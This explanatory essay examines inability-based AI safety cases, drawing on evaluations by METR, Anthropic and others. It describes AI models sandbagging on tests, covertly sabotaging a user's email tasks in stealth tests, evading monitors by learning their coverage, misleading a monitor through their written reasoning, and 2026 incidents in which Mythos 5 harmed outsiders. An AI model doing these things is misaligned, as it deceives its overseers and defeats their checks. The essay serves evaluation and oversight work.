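A developer has to decide whether to release a model even when testers can't settle why it failed. The developer may justify its decision with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. The simplest kind, called an inability argument, relies on failed tests to show that the model lacks a dangerous capability. If a model can't break into a company's network even when it tries, nobody can use it for that, and it can't do so on its own initiative. A wrong diagnosis of the failures can make this argument worthless.

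### Five premises

Suppose a model has failed a set of hacking tasks. The argument for releasing it has five premises:

1. Serious harm requires a certain capability, such as breaking into a defended network without expert help.
2. A model with that capability would pass the test if it tried under good enough conditions.
3. The test conditions were at least as favourable as those of real use.
4. The model tried.
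5. The model failed.

If all five claims are true, the model can't cause the harm. The score establishes only the fifth. If the developer is 90% sure of each of the other four, and the four are independent, the chance that all four are true is only about 66%. If one of them is false, the model might still be harmless, but the failed test would no longer show that.

| Why the model failed | Premise that is false |
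|---|---|
| Missing information | 3, if the model would have the information in real use |
| Missing capability | None |
| Poor elicitation | 3, if somebody could get more out of the model in real use |
| Disposition to hold back | 4 |
| Faulty test | 2, if only the grader knew a requirement; 5, if the grader rejected a correct answer |

A safety case that relies on a model failing a dangerous-capability evaluation works only if the model lacked the capability. A developer that wants to release the model therefore has a reason to prefer that diagnosis, and should have to rule out the others.

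The first premise doesn't depend on why the model failed. It is false if the harm is possible without the capability, for instance if a human attacker does the hardest step and leaves the rest to the model.

### Information that an attacker would supply

The third premise deserves the most attention because withholding information can make a test look demanding. Suppose the developer will release the model if it breaks into fewer than 10 of 100 practice networks. The model breaks into 4 when given only an address, and 55 when given a diagram of the network and one employee's password. These numbers are invented, but real attackers steal or buy passwords. The first result would lead the developer to release a model that such attackers could use to break in more than half the time.

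The reference reader for a test of usefulness was a competent person with ordinary professional knowledge, but for an inability argument it should be the best-informed person the safety case is meant to cover. A novice who wants to make a dangerous pathogen may not know which details the model needs, but a trained biologist will. A test that leaves out those details could support a claim about novices but would provide no useful evidence about biologists.

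Testers can also supply too much information. If they hand over the administrator's password, almost any model will get into the system, so its success is little evidence of ability. They could instead run the test with different amounts of information, from only the system's address to everything an insider would know, and report a score for each. The safety case can then state which attackers it covers.

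The premise can also become false after release. Somebody may publish a guide that supplies what the model lacks, or a second model may supply it.

When a developer uses a model internally, the model may be able to read in the company's code how the monitoring works and which actions it covers. If testers assess whether the model can evade monitoring in a small artificial environment without those files, it will have less information during the test than in actual use.

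### Two templates

In 2024 Goemans and colleagues published a template for an inability argument about hacking. The developer describes how a model could contribute to serious attacks, chooses tasks that stand in for them, specifies the test conditions and explains how the results support the claim that the model lacks the dangerous ability. The template was practical when leading models failed most of the difficult hacking tasks. Models have since improved greatly, but other safety cases have the same structure.

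In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues consider scheming, in which a model knowingly and covertly pursues a goal that its developer did not intend. They argue that a model would need two abilities to do severe harm this way. It would have to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans, because ordinary oversight has usually been enough to stop less skilled people from sabotaging a company. It would also need basic situational awareness, which is an understanding of what it is and how it is being run. On this argument, a model that lacks either ability could not do severe harm by scheming.

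Phuong and colleagues built five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. In one stealth test, the model writes to-do lists from a user's email while secretly trying to make the user miss a meeting, and has to hide the evidence. In one awareness test, the model needs a database tool that its settings have disabled, and has to discover this and change the settings. The safety case holds if a model passes fewer than four of the stealth tests or fewer than nine of the awareness tests. The seven models they tested, all from 2025 or earlier, fell short of both thresholds. They count two stealth tests and three awareness tests as passed.

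Phuong and colleagues accept that these cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary. The template calls for stealth at the level of the top 5% of humans, but some of the human samples had only five people, so a model had to beat only the average of the top half. This lower bar makes the case more cautious, because a model passes more easily and the developer can no longer use the argument once it does.

Other choices also weaken the safety case. The researchers optimized prompts only for the Gemini models and reused the best ones for GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, so they have less confidence in the results for those four models, which casts doubt on premise 3. The awareness tests also don't explain the model's settings, because discovering them is the ability under test. This is reasonable if a real model would have to discover them too, but a company may give its agents documentation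 that explains them.

Premise 4 is harder to defend. Phuong and colleagues explicitly tell the model to be stealthy or break rules, which should remove any doubt about what the task is. But their diagram of the argument goes directly from low scores to missing ability, with no separate claim that the model tried. A model that could already scheme well might fail these tests on purpose and hide it. A model without situational awareness couldn't do this, but the tests are supposed to establish whether the model has that awareness.

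For the models tested, inability is still the more likely explanation. In the email test, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o worked out that they should delete the key message, but no model faked a reply to it or cleaned the log, and none succeeded in 50 attempts. The models seem to have really tried but been able to do only the first part of the task. The result is also compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%.

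### When elicitation bounds the risk

An inability argument needs an upper bound on what the model could do in use, and a test score is at best a lower bound. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research, explains how elicitation might provide the upper bound. Testers replace the people or the model they are worried about with a substitute at least as dangerous, so if the substitute can't do the harm, the original can't either.

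When the concern is that people will misuse a model, a developer can test this by having a team try to misuse it. In the essay's example, 100 full-time contractors stand in for terrorists who act alone. The team probably has more people and more skill than all the likely attackers combined, so its failure is good evidence that they would fail too. The team could not stand in for everyone who might work on a model with public weights, because new training methods may keep improving that model for years. A developer that keeps the weights secure can repeat the test as methods improve and restrict the model if the result changes.

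When the worry is about the model itself, the substitute is a version of the model that shows its full ability. Evaluators can try to get this version by training the model to follow all instructions, including harmful ones, and then prompting it. Redwood Research thinks this will remove tendencies that also appear during the training. For example, if a model is reluctant to do anything harmful, its trainers can reward it for doing some harmful tasks. The method may not remove sandbagging if the model holds back only on a few strategically important tasks that the training doesn't include.

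The other way is to train the model directly on the dangerous kind of task, as the researchers did after the auditing game. This can also miss sandbagging. Suppose testers have ten dangerous tasks, train on a random five and test on the other five. If the model sandbags on exactly one of the ten, there is a 50% chance that this task is in the test set, where training never corrects the sandbagging directly. With so few tasks, drawing the training and test sets from the same source provides little of the usual assurance.

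Training a model on human demonstrations may also replace its own methods with weaker ones. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did. A model that learned to work like the experts might lose some of the advantage its own methods give it. The essay suggests reinforcement learning as a remedy, but that still requires graders who can recognise good work.

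A developer can instead argue that sandbagging is unlikely. A model that holds back on only a few tasks will have an odd pattern of strengths and weaknesses, and training may remove the habit from a model that holds back on many. This argument holds for familiar skills but is much weaker for an ability such as fooling a probe, because nobody knows how good a model of a given size should be at that.

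METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI agents, supported premise 4 in another way when it evaluated GPT-5. Its *Progress Report* (2025) explains that an AI review of the model's written reasoning helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about whether METR could trust the results. Showing that a model tried becomes harder as models improve. The same evidence would be weaker for GPT-6 Astra, for example, because that model could usually hide deliberate errors from a monitor of its reasoning when told to.

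### When the model stops failing

An inability argument also needs a test that the model fails. In June 2026, METR ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to get a quick upper bound on the model's ability (METR, 2026). The model solved some tasks that no public model tested by METR had solved before, and METR could not set an upper bound without more hard tasks.

METR still judged Mythos 5 probably unable to fully and reliably automate leading research projects that take several weeks. It relied on trends across models, a little extra information from Anthropic, and the model's remaining mistakes. Mythos 5 sometimes misread subtle instructions, and it chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task. These mistakes look like poor judgment, but better instructions might have prevented some of them. They are much weaker evidence of inability than consistent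 failure on a test that a capable model would pass.

For the next model, Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) ran only a few tests of its own. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

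Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) could still give strong reassurance about harms that would require Claude Opus 4 to work reliably for a long time without detection. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had largely outgrown Anthropic's tests of autonomous research, and the company relied instead on a survey of 16 staff and concluded that the risk from automated research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that this conclusion lacked adequate support. A survey avoids the problem of a model sandbagging on tests, but it would still mislead if the model also sandbagged in its daily work, because staff would see only mediocre work.

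### Anthropic's claim about covert capabilities

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* covers models that existed on 15 July, including Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal system called Model 2. Its section on misalignment is about the risk that a model might use its access inside an organisation to cause a catastrophe later, for example by sabotaging safety research, hiding flaws in code or copying itself to outside computers. The models are clearly good at programming, so the section's first claim is only that they are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities".

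Anthropic defines covert capabilities as the ability to intentionally undermine the oversight that the company relies on, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Mowshowitz summarises the evidence that the models are poor at complicated reasoning that they don't write down, at leaving relevant thoughts out of their written reasoning, at disguising their actions and at misbehaving selectively.

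Each of these findings is a small inability argument and needs the same premises. Mowshowitz objects that the evidence comes from evaluations, which a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise. He is somewhat reassured by tools that translate a model's internal states into text, though Anthropic itself treats their output as weak evidence.

The later claims depend heavily on the first. Anthropic divides the risk from misalignment into three kinds: misalignment it knows about, unknown misalignment that appears across many situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular ones. For each kind i it multiplies the probability pᵢ that the misalignment exists, the harm hᵢ it would be expected to do without safeguards, and the fraction uᵢ of the harm that safeguards would fail to prevent:

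R = p₁h₁u₁ + p₂h₂u₂ + p₃h₃u₃.

If the first claim is false, both p and u can rise. In an example with invented numbers, a model has a 10% chance of being widely misaligned before any tests, and an aligned model always passes them. A misaligned model passes 90% of the time if it has strong covert capabilities and 5% of the time if it doesn't. After a pass, the probability of misalignment is 9.1% if the model has these capabilities and 0.6% if it lacks them. If safeguards would prevent 10% of the harm from a model with these capabilities and 80% of the harm from one without, the expected harm is about 74 times as great with them. Even if there is only a 5% chance that the model has them, that case accounts for about four-fifths of the total risk. The safety case therefore has to establish the first claim with much more confidence than the word "unlikely" suggests.

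Anthropic's case for its safeguards shows the same dependence. Anthropic argues that a model would need many attempts to do serious harm, that monitors could see many of them, and that staff would notice at least one and act on it. If monitors have an independent 10% chance of catching each attempt, they have a 96% chance of catching at least one of 30. But a model that had learned which actions the monitors cover could avoid them, and additional attempts would then do much less to raise the chance of detection.

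Anthropic acknowledges these limits. It says that covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes and might change suddenly as models grow, and that models may recognise evaluations more often than it thinks. According to Mowshowitz, it also concedes that many other claims would fail if the first claim were false. He complains that such concessions don't change the conclusions.

Anthropic raised one risk rating from "very low" in February to "low" now, and attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the incidents in cybersecurity tests. But when it published the report, it had not reviewed the transcripts of the British test, in which Mythos 5 behaved worst.

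Those incidents also show that the first claim doesn't fully support the claims that rest on it. Mythos 5's written reasoning misled a monitor, but nobody has shown that it intended to. A model that convinces itself of something false can defeat oversight without any skill at concealment, so weak covert capabilities don't guarantee that Anthropic would notice. Mowshowitz makes a similar point about the test runs with unintended internet access, which Anthropic discovered only in a later review prompted by events at OpenAI. Anthropic says a wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no further incidents as serious. That is some reassurance about past conduct, but it doesn't show that monitors would catch the next case in time.

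### METR's reviews

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this case for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

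Their review was fairly brief and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it, but made no redactions, and the conclusions did not change during its checks.

The reason a model is judged low-risk matters more than the rating itself. If the model is safe because it is aligned, a more capable successor trained the same way might be safe too. But if it is safe because it can't yet carry out the harm, the safety case no longer holds once a successor can. A developer that mistakes inability for alignment will expect its safety case to last longer than it does.

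METR's November reviews dealt with automated research. Anthropic's threshold for concern is progress at twice the pace it had before AI began to speed it up. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic thought its models had not reached this threshold but was less confident than before. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

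Measuring the pace of real work has an advantage over a test because the model has the documents, tools and time it has in actual use. This makes premise 3 true by design, at least for that company. Premise 4 is still in doubt. The threats in Anthropic's report include a model that quietly gives less than full effort across many safety research tasks. If such a model also held back in other research, it would lower the measured pace too.

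Readers outside the company see less of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep information from other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions freely. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgment where the evidence is most ambiguous.

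### Seeing sandbagging where there is ignorance

A tester who worries about premise 4 can make the opposite mistake and accuse an honest model of sandbagging. In the auditing game, the blue team wrongly suspected all three benign models in the first phase. Even a much better detector would raise many false alarms if sandbagging is rare. Suppose 1% of models sandbag, and a detector flags 90% of those and 10% of the rest. Of every 1,000 models, it would flag 9 sandbaggers and 99 honest ones, so only about 8% of its alarms would be correct.

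For a safety case, this mistake is usually less dangerous than the reverse, because the developer assumes that the model can do more than it can. OpenAI accepts an error in this direction when it counts Astra's refused biology questions as correct. But false alarms may still lead the developer to delay or restrict a useful model for no reason, and staff who have investigated many of them may not look carefully at the next alarm.

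Investigating suspected sandbagging can also make a model more dangerous. The most reliable remedy is to train the model on the tasks where it seems to hold back, but if those tasks involve making weapons and the model simply lacked the knowledge, the training may supply it. Testers should therefore train a separate copy and keep it secure. If the copy still does badly after thorough training, the developer can defend the inability argument whether or not the original was sandbagging. If the copy does well, the developer should stop claiming that the model is incapable in the hands of anyone who could train it the same way.

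### A better prompt and an unchanged model

Testers can also misdiagnose harmful behavior. If they blame missing context when the cause is a misaligned disposition, they will naturally try to fix it with a clearer prompt, which doesn't change the model.

Anthropic's first account of the 2026 incidents came close to this. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, on a letter to Congress in which Anthropic blamed the incidents on the test's misconfiguration "rather than evidence of misaligned goals". Anthropic later retreated from the letter, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledged the company could have handled it better. By the end of August, Anthropic was blaming its models' alignment as well as its own security.

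If Anthropic had kept to the first diagnosis, it could have closed the internet connection, corrected the false statement in the prompt and stopped there. Both changes were worth making, but a model willing to harm outsiders to complete a narrow task would have been just as willing to do so in other work, where nobody had written a warning against it.

The wrong diagnosis would also have damaged the safety case. Anthropic claims that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. A developer that attributes every incident to misconfiguration will record little misalignment, which will make the claim look stronger than it is.

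A clearer prompt can still be part of a safety case if the developer treats it as a safeguard with its own failure rate. For example, the reminder that usually stopped Mythos 5 worked much less often after the model had taken a few more turns. To find out whether the model itself has improved, testers should leave out the reminder and use situations its writers didn't anticipate.

### What rules and company policies require

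The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, addresses premises 3 and 4. Companies sign it voluntarily to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories whose models pose systemic risks must use state-of-the-art elicitation that minimises the risk that testers draw out too little of what the model can do, and the risk that the model deceives them, for example by sandbagging. The elicitation must at least match both what the relevant malicious users could draw out and the conditions in which signatories expect people to use the model.

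An evaluation that matches the conditions of use should include the information that users would supply, although the Code's examples are tools and scaffolding. The Code sets no standard for how sure a developer must be that a model was not sandbagging, and such a standard would be hard to write because current methods detect sandbagging poorly. California's SB 53 is less demanding than the Code. It requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks, but lets them choose how to elicit capabilities.

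Company policies have contained similar commitments. Anthropic's October 2024 policy required tests of models without safety training, on the assumption that attackers might get around safeguards or steal the weights. Testers also had to consider the prompting, scaffolding and fine-tuning that a realistic attacker could use. OpenAI's April 2025 framework listed sandbagging as a research category, for risks that OpenAI did not yet track as formally as biological or cyber threats.

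These policies change often. Since its previous risk report, Anthropic has revised its thresholds for automated research and for new biological and chemical weapons. It also no longer promises to slow down or stop on its own if it can't show that the risk is acceptable. Calvin counts this against the company, while Amodei defends it as necessary flexibility. Mowshowitz accepts that rules sometimes need relaxing, but wants a much higher bar, especially when a model is close to a threshold. His caution seems right for inability arguments in particular, because a developer that is free to move the threshold can avoid finding out whether a poor test result means that the model lacks an ability or that nobody has drawn it out.
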